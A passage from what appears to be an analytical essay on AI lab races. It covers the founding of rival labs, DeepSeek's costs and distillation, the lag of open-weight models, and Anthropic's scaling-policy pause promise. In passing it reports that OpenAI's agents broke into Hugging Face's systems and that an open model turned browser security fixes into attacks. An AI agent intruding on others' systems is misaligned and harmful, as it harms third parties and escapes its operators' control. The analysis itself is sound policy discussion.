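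Rivalry was certainly part of the cause. OpenAI grew out of its founders' distrust of DeepMind under Google, and Anthropic grew out of its founders' distrust of OpenAI under Altman. The scaling laws also gave Anthropic's founders a reason to hurry. One person who left OpenAI with Amodei told Hao that the cost of training a frontier model would keep rising, which put them "on a clock" if they wanted to compete.

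### Proof that people wanted it

ChatGPT showed that millions of people wanted to talk to a language model. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reported that the response was "an earthshaking surprise" inside OpenAI. Some employees had doubted the project would succeed, because Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped months earlier and Meta had withdrawn another model, Galactica. Before ChatGPT's release, several companies knew how to build a similar chatbot, but none had evidence that the public would use it.

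Companies and investors spent far more on scaling after ChatGPT appeared. Hao concluded that before then, even in Silicon Valley, no company or investor except OpenAI had put unqualified sums into it. A Chinese AI researcher told her that nobody in China would have given a team a billion dollars to develop a technology without a clear idea of its use, and that Chinese companies and investors began funding gigantic models enthusiastically only after ChatGPT.

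Four of the six labs started in the eight months after ChatGPT's release. The release is the best explanation for the timing of Moonshot and Mistral, and probably of xAI. It explains DeepSeek less well, because Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, had already bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Safe Superintelligence doesn't fit, because Sutskever planned to sell nothing until he had built a superintelligence. Inflection was founded eight months before ChatGPT came out, though ChatGPT surely helped Suleyman raise $1.3 billion in June 2023.

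How much of the rush to blame on OpenAI depends on how long another company would have taken to show the same thing. One critic of the safety-motivated labs guesses at least a few years. That seems too long, because five other developers or partnerships had announced models of GPT-3's size by the end of 2021, and Character.AI, founded by two former Google researchers, opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022. But the developers of those large models could all read OpenAI's paper first, and Anthropic, the other company with a good chatbot in 2022, would not have existed without OpenAI. A delay of one or two years seems more plausible, though nobody can show it.

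Existing labs also respond to one another's demonstrations. According to The Indian Express, Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in late 2024 after he saw OpenAI's early success with them. When Anthropic released a powerful update to its coding tool, Claude Code, a year later, OpenAI put more resources into its own coding product. This sped up an existing lab, which in the toy model shortens the wait just as adding a new one does.

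### Investors' money

Amodei told Perrigo that AI has simple components and that "anyone can build it if they have enough money". He estimated that training Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024, cost between $30 million and $300 million, and he expected frontier models that year to cost about $1 billion. If he is right, a new lab mainly needs investors.

Investors who worried about AI helped fund the safety-motivated labs. Some of Anthropic's earliest funding came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Sam Bankman-Fried later invested $500 million through his cryptocurrency firm, FTX. But apart from Musk, who helped fund OpenAI and then xAI, such investors were not the main backers of the six entrants. Inflection's large 2023 round came from Microsoft, Nvidia and a few very rich individuals. Alibaba became a major investor in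 Moonshot, and High-Flyer funded DeepSeek.

The success of the earlier labs may still have drawn these investors in. Mistral raised €105 million within weeks of its founding, and Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within three months, both without a product. Investors probably paid so much for a few people with good résumés because they had just seen what a similar group had done at OpenAI. That helps explain Mistral, Safe Superintelligence, xAI and the growth of Inflection, but not DeepSeek, which had no outside investors.

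### The charge against Anthropic's founders

In September 2025 a critic from within the AI safety community called Anthropic's leading researchers "moderate accelerationists", arguing that they had twice sped up AI and given safety as the reason both times. The first time was at OpenAI, where Amodei wanted GPT-3 to be as big as possible and to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, although some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. He thought OpenAI should build the model fast but not release it immediately. OpenAI was selling access to it within weeks of announcing it. The second time was when they founded Anthropic as a competitor. In the critic's view, each choice shortened the time available so much that nothing Anthropic did afterwards could make up for it.

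Amodei planned to gain a lead with GPT-3 and then use it to work on safety. That plan works only for someone who controls both the lead and the release. Amodei controlled neither, because OpenAI published its methods and Altman decided when to sell the model.

The first charge is about Anthropic's founders rather than the company. They built GPT-3 before Anthropic existed, so a world without Anthropic would still have GPT-3. Removing GPT-3 too means imagining that they took up different work several years earlier. That comparison is a fair way to judge their careers, but it can't be used to measure the harm of founding Anthropic.

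The critic acknowledged that the case was one-sided and left out good things Anthropic's staff had done. An employee who had joined the company in 2021 replied that many of the critic's factual claims were wrong, but gave few details. Another reader argued that persuading safety-minded people to stay out of frontier research slows it only a little and mostly leaves the work to people who care less about safety. George's colleague makes much the same argument in Williams's example, but it fits someone taking a job better than someone founding a lab.

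Tallinn also replied, since the criticism extended to investors. He wrote that Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the same amount from venture capitalists, perhaps at a higher valuation, and that in most alternative worlds they did. As he understood it, they preferred investors like him because they wanted to limit the profit motive's influence on their early strategy. He allowed that having such investors might have helped them recruit. He also accepted as fair the criticism that a person deciding whether to invest should perhaps choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons similarly.

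Tallinn had an obvious interest in concluding that Anthropic would have existed without his money, but the conclusion is plausible. Several other groups that left OpenAI have raised venture capital without difficulty. This defends the investor but not the founders, because it leaves open what would have happened if Amodei had never asked anybody for money. It does help Anthropic in one respect. If venture capitalists were already willing to back such founders in 2021, they did not need Anthropic's example to persuade them.

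Some critics go further and blame Anthropic's split from OpenAI for xAI and Inflection, saying it intensified the race. The usual answer is that both would have started anyway once ChatGPT came out. This is convincing for xAI, because Musk's stated targets were OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. It is wrong about Inflection, which Suleyman founded before ChatGPT came out, but that timing favors Anthropic even more, because Anthropic didn't release a product until a year after Inflection's founding. The usual answer also doesn't clear OpenAI, which made ChatGPT.

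So the case that Anthropic caused new labs to form is weak, and the case that OpenAI did is much stronger. Anthropic probably led OpenAI to release ChatGPT some months earlier and later pushed it to work faster, but there is no good evidence that any of the six labs exists because of Anthropic. Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence would not exist in anything like their present form without OpenAI, and Moonshot and Mistral would probably have started later. DeepMind's part is harder to judge. Its founders trained some of the later labs' founders, and OpenAI's founders started it because they feared DeepMind.

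### What induced entry does to the arithmetic

With five equal labs in the toy model, the expected wait is two years, and one lab stopping today lengthens it by half a year. Suppose that this lab's founding led to two of the others. Without it, there would be only two labs and the wait would be five years, so founding it shortened the wait by three years. That is six times the delay from stopping today, so the excuse that others would do it anyway is that much weaker for founding the lab than for continuing to run it.

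The record of 2022 to 2024 suggests an intermediate case, in which the other labs would have started anyway, but later. Say that without the first lab, the two induced labs would have entered D years late. For those D years two labs would work alone, with an expected wait of five years. If neither had succeeded by then, four labs would continue, with 2.5 years still to wait on average. The chance that neither has succeeded after D years is e^(−0.2D), so the expected wait is

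5 − 2.5e^(−0.2D)

Subtracting the two years that the world with five labs has to wait gives the cost of the lab's existence.

| How much later the two labs would have entered | Expected wait if the first lab had never existed | Years lost because it existed |
|---|---|---|
| No later | 2.5 years | 0.5 |
| 1 year | 2.95 years | 0.95 |
| 2 years | 3.32 years | 1.32 |
| 5 years | 4.08 years | 2.08 |
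| Never | 5 years | 3 |

A lab that brings two rivals forward by one year almost doubles the years lost because of it, which raises the amount of extra care it must provide. One of five equal labs has a 20% chance of being first, so its extra care must be worth five times the years lost. That is 2.5 years of preparation if the lab prompted no rivals, almost five years if it brought two rivals forward by a year, and fifteen years if those rivals would never have existed without it.

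Anthropic probably belongs near the top of the table. OpenAI belongs lower, since it affected more labs, probably by more than a year. But the table overstates the effect of the real entrants, because it assumes they are as strong as the lab that prompted them to enter. Inflection stopped competing after two years, and in June 2026 Moonshot, DeepSeek and xAI were still five to eight months behind the best earlier models.

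### Whether the past still counts

A lab can accept all of this and reply that its rivals now exist and would carry on if it closed. The entry it induced is a sunk cost, so the decision about whether to stop depends on the half-year and not on the three years. The reply is correct about that one decision.

But it covers only the labs that have already entered. A lab that stays open keeps publishing, losing staff to start-ups and showing investors what is possible. Suppose one more lab will enter soon if one of the five carries on, but not if it stops. The choice is then between six labs and four, and stopping gains 0.83 years instead of 0.5. A lab's history is the best available evidence of how many more rivals it will attract, so the forecast should include that history even though nobody can undo it.

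The history is also evidence about the founders' judgment. The case for founding a safety-motivated lab depends on the founders' estimates of how rivals will respond and how much more careful than other labs their own will be. Altman did not mention in his 2015 email that a new lab might lead to others, and in 2022 OpenAI failed to predict ChatGPT's success. People who have been wrong about such things should trust their next estimate less, and so should anyone who relies on it.

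Always starting the count from today also means that a lab never has to count the rivals it causes to enter. When founders are deciding whether to start a lab, induced entry is speculative and easy to leave out, and once it has happened, it can't be undone. Founders can act on the full harm only before they begin, so an honest case for founding a lab needs an estimate, however rough, of the rivals it will create. None of the private or public arguments that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic have released contains such an estimate.

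A fair assessment also counts the good the labs did, compared with the same world in which they never existed. ChatGPT made regulators pay attention to AI, and by July 2023 Amodei was testifying to senators about its dangers. Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar policies. It is hard to say whether these gains were worth starting the rush a year or more earlier, particularly because the policies were voluntary.

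A lab whose founding was a mistake may still do more good than harm by carrying on, if its extra care is worth more than the 2.5 years that the exit comparison requires. But by helping to crowd the field, it made a joint agreement to slow down harder to reach, so it has a stronger obligation than a latecomer to work for such an agreement and to accept a larger share of the burden.

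## 2025: DeepSeek and the revised baseline for American labs

DeepSeek, a lab funded by Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, released two models within a month, V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. They changed what American labs could mean when they argued that powerful AI would be built anyway. OpenAI's founders had worried about China in 2017, when the Chinese rival was a government plan described in a news article. By the end of January 2025, anyone could download a rival Chinese model.

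### What DeepSeek built

V3 is a language model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) claims results comparable to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

R1 is V3 with further training in reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes the method. DeepSeek gave the model problems whose answers a computer can check and rewarded it only for correct final answers, without showing it how a person would reason. During training, a trial version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek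 added more stages of training to produce R1.

The obvious comparison was o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed in September 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer version of the paper, reports that R1 scored 79.8% on AIME against 79.2% for o1, and 49.2% against 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. R1 did worse on factual recall (30.1% against 47.0% on SimpleQA) and on one of the coding tests (53.3% against 61.7% on Aider). DeepSeek could not easily use o1 from mainland China, so it took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, and the test conditions may have differed.

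### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek estimated the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. It published a separate figure of $294,000 for R1 in September 2025, with the *Nature* paper. Both figures are the number of Nvidia H800 chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
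| V3: extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final training of its behaviour | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: making the training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: final training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The $294,000 figure for R1 is small because it leaves out the cost of training V3, the model R1 was built on. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains this, but many headlines gave the figure as the cost of the whole model.

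DeepSeek states that the V3 figure covers only the official training run, and excludes earlier research and experiments with designs, algorithms and data. For R1, DeepSeek says it did preparatory work on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, using Nvidia's older A100 chips, but does not give the cost. Neither figure includes salaries. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that outside estimates for the whole V3 project range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million. This makes the usual comparison with American labs unfair. Altman said in 2023 that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million, according to CTV News, but that amount may cover more than one final run.

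These omissions matter for the replacement baseline because the cost of entry determines how many developers could take a leading lab's place. Thousands of firms could raise $6 million, but far fewer could have built V3. The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's resources comes from an unconfirmed report that it had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. The H800 belongs to that generation, and at that price the 2,048 H800s that trained V3 would cost around $41 million and make up only 4% of the stock. DeepSeek presumably used much of the rest for research. If the report is right, matching DeepSeek would have cost closer to $1 billion than $6 million, and R1 added few plausible replacements besides DeepSeek itself.

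### Whether restraint still achieves anything

The bluntest conclusion from R1 is that an American lab achieves little by holding back, because a Chinese lab will soon build the same thing and give it away. The speed of R1's release supports this. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, but DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, four months after OpenAI previewed o1.

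DeepSeek adds almost nothing to the argument about whether a single lab should stop, though. Four American labs were almost level by the spring of 2025, and if any one of them had stopped, the other three would have filled the gap long before DeepSeek did. The release did weaken the case for all the American labs slowing down together, because they could no longer assume that a joint pause would leave nobody close behind them and had to ask how many months their lead would last.

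The argument that "China will build it" also assumes a fixed baseline, but governments can change it. Days after R1 came out, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought several American companies would certainly have the chips, and that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting them. On that view, the number of developers that could replace an American lab depends on American policy.

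Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) drew the opposite lesson that same week, arguing that the controls may have sped up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use their chips more efficiently. There is some evidence for this, since Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips, and much of V3's engineering went into keeping chips busy while they waited for data from one another. Amodei replied that DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals, and that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations. Neither side can prove its point, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have done with unrestricted chips.

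### Whether DeepSeek was on trend

Amodei mainly argued that people had misread the price. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train 9 to 12 months earlier, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He put V3 behind Sonnet by about a factor of two in training cost, an estimate he called generous to DeepSeek, so V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet. V3 would therefore be on trend if Sonnet had cost $45 million. Amodei would not give Sonnet's exact cost, but said DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that". He concluded that V3 came close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older, at a good deal less cost.

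Amodei had reasons to play down V3, since he runs a competitor and was arguing for export controls that would hurt DeepSeek. Still, the only secret information his argument depends on is Sonnet's training cost, and the argument explains why V3 should not have surprised people who knew the field. He thought R1 was less of an achievement than V3 because it essentially replicated o1, at a time when spending a little on the new kind of training still produced large gains. Several companies could temporarily do the same, he wrote, but this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending rose.

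That forecast has not done well so far. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, so the followers lost some ground but were still close. They also did not need as much compute as the leaders. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, against 150.0 for GPT-5, from August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI about eleven times as much. Amodei's fourfold trend accounts for a factor of about two over the five and a half months between the two releases. The remaining factor of six would have to come from efficiency at Moonshot, training on other models' outputs or an error in the speculative GPT-5 estimate.

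### If DeepSeek only follows

Some people are reassured that DeepSeek relies on American work. If it can only copy, they argue, it can't replace the labs it copies, and an American lab that stopped would slow China down too. Suppose a leading American lab reaches some capability in January, a second American lab reaches it in March, and a Chinese developer reaches it in May. Either the Chinese developer always arrives four months after whoever is first, or it would have arrived in May working entirely alone.

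| Who stops | First American lab | Chinese developer that always follows by four months | Chinese developer working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | January | May | May |
| The leader | March | July | May |
| Both American labs | None | No date, since it has nobody to follow | May |

If the leader stops, the follower slips from May to July. This two-month delay equals the gap between the two American labs and doesn't depend on the follower's own four-month lag. So even if DeepSeek copies everything, one American lab stopping would delay it by no more than the time another American lab takes to catch up.

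The table is also relevant to the fear of losing to China. When the leader stops, the American lead over a developer that only copies is still four months, from March to July, but the lead over a developer working alone shrinks to two. The more a developer copies, the less a pause shortens the American lead. A lab therefore can't consistently claim both that Chinese developers only copy and that pausing would let them overtake.

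A real developer falls somewhere in between. If half its speed comes from following, it slips by about one month instead of two.

A pure follower is never first, so in the toy model it adds nothing to the combined rate at which labs approach the capability, and its existence doesn't reduce the harm attributable to the leaders. That is right if the danger comes from the first system to have the capability, wherever it is. But if the danger comes from criminals getting the capability, the date the follower reaches it is often the one that matters, particularly if the follower releases its weights. The leader is then partly responsible for that date too, having brought it forward by two months.

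### How much DeepSeek depended on American labs

Everything DeepSeek did rests in some sense on published American work. V3 is a transformer, and the scaling laws published in 2020 had shown that training at that size would be worthwhile. More recently, DeepSeek benefited from o1. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users and never published its method, but the model showed that the approach worked, and knowing that can save a follower from wasting money on approaches that don't.

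American labs make a more serious accusation, that of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to a great many questions. According to Scientific American, the media reported in January 2025 that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of doing this with OpenAI's models. Anthropic has since accused Chinese labs of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

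When referees for *Nature* asked, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They admitted that V3 had learned from the web and so would have absorbed whatever AI-generated text was there. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure, but other labs' attempts to reproduce R1 suggested to him that DeepSeek's recipe could work without OpenAI's outputs.

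The denial covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI, so it doesn't address Anthropic's charge or apply to Moonshot, Z.ai or later DeepSeek models. The critics Axios cites mostly don't dispute the facts. They say that distillation is a normal part of AI development, and that Anthropic is poorly placed to complain after paying $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

DeepSeek has itself shown how well distillation works. It used about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions, to train six smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Guo and colleagues report that these outperformed the ordinary versions of the models they were based on. A developer that could collect as many examples from Claude or GPT-5 would have good reason to do so.

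There is also strong evidence that DeepSeek worked independently. It had already tested its methods for compressing what a model keeps in memory while reading, and for dividing work among parts of the network, on V2, the model before V3. It developed a new way to balance that work and was the first to demonstrate training a model of V3's size in a faster, less precise number format. It trained R1 with GRPO, an algorithm its researchers had published in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI previewed o1, so it was already working on this kind of training. The final step from V3 to R1 cost only $294,000, which suggests DeepSeek would have tried it without outside encouragement.

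DeepSeek also influenced American labs. Amodei expected them to adopt its efficiency gains, and Sun thought that almost all the year's work on training language models by trial and error might owe something to R1. An American lab that had stopped developing models in 2024 would have missed the chance to build on R1.

The case for DeepSeek's independence is weakest on chips, because it trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia hardware. Nvidia confirmed, according to The Decoder, that it delivered the H800s before American restrictions took effect. Amodei thought that if DeepSeek had any H100s, which Washington has always banned for export to China, someone must have smuggled them. Huawei trained its PanGu-α model on its own Ascend chips as early as 2021, so training on Chinese hardware is possible, but Amodei and his co-author Matt Pottinger judged the best Ascend chips substantially weaker than Nvidia's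 and doubted that Huawei could make enough of them. This dependence matters little to the question of replacement, though, because DeepSeek's chip supply would stay the same if OpenAI stopped tomorrow.

DeepSeek would probably have built something like R1 without o1, though some months later. R1's successors are harder to judge, because nobody outside the labs knows how many of their training examples came from American models.

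### How far behind the followers are

Estimates of the gap depend on whether researchers compare open-weight models with closed ones or Chinese models with American ones. These comparisons overlap but are not the same. For example, OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, while Alibaba sold access to Qwen3-Max without publishing its weights.

By most general measures, open-weight models lag closed ones by three or four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that, on Artificial Analysis's index, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 still scored 51, well behind the 60 scored by Claude Fable 5, the best closed model of the time.

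The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found GLM-5.2 about equal to Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old, on narrow hacking tasks, and about equal to Opus 4.5, then seven months old, on longer simulated attacks. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but significantly below the strongest closed American models.

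| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* | Llama 3 405B with GPT-4 | More than a year |
| Amodei, January 2025 | V3 with American models | 7 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight with best closed models | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight with best closed models | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
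| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 with closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, judging furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

AISI thinks the cyber gap is narrowing because it had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. The October figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, falls where AISI's two ranges overlap, so the apparent narrowing may only reflect a difference between tests. AISI also reported that in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever seen. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps, so its result gives little idea of how long an open model will take to match the newer ones.

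The true gap may be wider than it appears on public tests. One comparison found it almost twice as large on private benchmarks, which developers can't tune their models to. If the comparison is right, a four-month gap on public tests could correspond to a true gap of about eight months. However, the researchers may have run the open models through hosting companies that degrade them slightly.

Matching a benchmark score is also easier than replacing a product. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no one used R1 for economically valuable work. By August 2026 they considered GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming tasks that had made Anthropic rich. If they are right, R1 was a weaker replacement for an American model in 2025 than its benchmark scores suggested, and the open models of 2026 are better replacements.

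### Capabilities that nobody can withdraw

A lab that runs a closed model on its own computers can refuse a customer, add a filter or switch the model off. In the summer of 2026, American export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios. No government could have done the same to R1, because by September 2025 people had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and DeepSeek had licensed them to modify it and pass it on.

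Safeguards hold up poorly when anyone can download the model. Guo and colleagues rated R1's inherent safety as moderate, about the level of GPT-4o, and better when DeepSeek combined it with a separate risk-control system. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave that system out, and Guo and colleagues concede that further training could compromise the protections in the model itself. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI had similar findings on newer models. Their safeguards were easy to get around because nobody controls access to the models.

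A developer that releases a model's weights therefore makes an irreversible decision for everyone. If DeepSeek closed tomorrow, copies of R1 would remain, so even the counterfactual in which DeepSeek exits includes the model. With an open-weight gap of four to seven months, a closed lab can keep a capability from criminals only by withdrawing the model quickly or never releasing it. Suppose Anthropic found that a model it had been selling for eight months was helping criminals to break into hospitals. Withdrawing it would end Anthropic's part in the harm, and perhaps protect its legal position, but by then the criminals could probably download something as good.

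Firefox's programmers, for example, publish security fixes before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim.

Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article called that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The critic has the stronger argument for institutions that are slow to update their software, which include most of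 the ones people worry about.

American labs disagree about policy on open-weight models. In the summer of 2026, Google and OpenAI signed an open letter against restricting these models, led by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban and that less capable open models were "a public good", but he asked for tighter control of chips. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly leave out open ones.

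### How long a pause would matter

In 2026, the benefit of one American lab pausing alone would end within weeks. Anthropic nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in seven weeks, so if OpenAI had stopped before building that model, the world would have reached the same capability level about seven weeks later, or somewhat later still if Anthropic had been learning from OpenAI. Stopping for a whole year would not have lengthened that delay. The first comparable open-weight model would have been delayed by zero to about seven weeks, depending on how much the Chinese labs' progress relies on following the leader.

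Seven weeks is long enough to test a finished model more thoroughly or to warn software companies about security holes it can find, but too short for most safety research.

A joint pause by the American labs would last longer than a pause by one lab before a rival caught up. In June 2026, Alibaba, the closest Chinese developer, was about seven months behind OpenAI at the recent pace of progress. If the Chinese labs kept up that pace on their own, one of them would draw level about seven months into an American pause. If half their speed had come from American models and papers, catching up would take about fourteen months. American labs' accusations of distillation by Chinese rivals support the longer estimate, and so the case for a joint pause.

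## Early 2026: Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

In September 2023, when no other lab had matched OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic promised to stop building stronger models whenever its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, citing its rivals. By then, any American lab that paused alone would have delayed frontier progress by only a few weeks.

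### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The promise was the core of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In it, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous germs. It placed its own models at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to add much risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse much easier than search engines and textbooks do, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophic" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

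Each level required safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to secure its systems well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the weights. Before releasing one, it had to have experts test the model and fail to get dangerous help from it.

Anthropic would test a model every three months, and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, to find out which level it had reached. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. That way, a model that came just short of triggering the warning at one test would still be safe at the next. If a model triggered the warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training. It also promised to manage its finances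 so that it could afford to stop.

The promise to pause applied even if rivals had already created the same danger. Anthropic measured risk against a baseline that left out other companies' language models, and wrote that a catastrophic risk from those models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. A careless competitor would not have qualified. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature. The board could still amend the policy, including the promise to pause, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

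Anthropic also wanted other labs to copy the policy. When announcing it, Anthropic hoped that a common standard would create a "race to the top", in which labs would have to solve the safety problems in their way before building the next model.

### How many labs followed

Two and a half years later, Anthropic (2026) counted this hope among the policy's successes, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight. Most other companies' frameworks came after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories agreed to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. Meta and xAI published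 their frameworks that February, though xAI's was a draft.

The share of frontier developers that had followed depends on who counts as one. The table uses the counts from the second section.

| Date and counting rule | Developers | Those with a published framework |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023, model above 10^25 FLOP | 3 | 1: OpenAI |
| June 2025, model above 10^25 FLOP | 12 | At least 6: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia |
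| June 2025, within a factor of ten of the largest run | 5 | All 5 |
| June 2026, within six months of the best model | 3 or 4 | All |

Excluding Anthropic, the mid-2025 share of large developers is five out of eleven, only slightly higher than the one in three of 2023. Among Anthropic's closest competitors, the share is 100 percent. So the race to the top reached the few American companies that could have beaten Anthropic to a dangerous capability, but largely missed those that would get there some months later.

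Most of the companies missing from the Seoul commitments were Chinese. Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese lab among the original sixteen signatories. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the other three Chinese developers in the June 2026 scores, did not sign. Their absence matters most for misuse, where the danger often begins when a lab behind the frontier releases its model weights.

### Influence or shared pressure

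The labs might have been responding to the same pressure rather than to Anthropic. Anthropic did not invent the idea, and in 2023 it credited the safety researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a testing group that later became METR, as well as policy proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States. ARC Evals and its collaborators were pitching the idea to AI companies in general, and the British government was asking for "responsible capability scaling" before its AI summit that November.

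The dates help a little to separate the two explanations. OpenAI published its framework a month after the British summit and three months after a direct competitor published one, so either could have prompted it. Government pressure better explains the other three frameworks, since Google DeepMind published days before the Seoul summit, and Meta and xAI published in the month of the deadline.

Since then, governments have begun to require such frameworks by law. Anthropic cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act as examples. OpenAI has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, which suggests that it is responding to those rules and not only copying Anthropic.

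But the labs' example may have shaped the laws themselves. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, says in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for all three laws. If so, Anthropic influenced the later adopters indirectly, through legislators who copied the first few labs.

Anthropic's influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. ARC Evals would still have had its idea, and the British government would still have held its summit. A founder who argues that another lab would have built the model anyway must also accept that another lab might have written the policy. That lab would probably have been OpenAI, perhaps six months or a year later. If that guess is right, Anthropic brought the frameworks forward by that much and perhaps made them stricter.

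### Claude 3 and the promise not to push the frontier

The 2023 policy limited how dangerous Anthropic's models could be, but it allowed them to be better than other labs' models. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, whose largest version, Opus, replaced GPT-4 at the top of Epoch AI's index after a year. Some people in the AI safety community objected that Anthropic had led them to believe, sometimes in private conversations, that it would not push the frontier forward. People at the company replied that it had made no such commitment.

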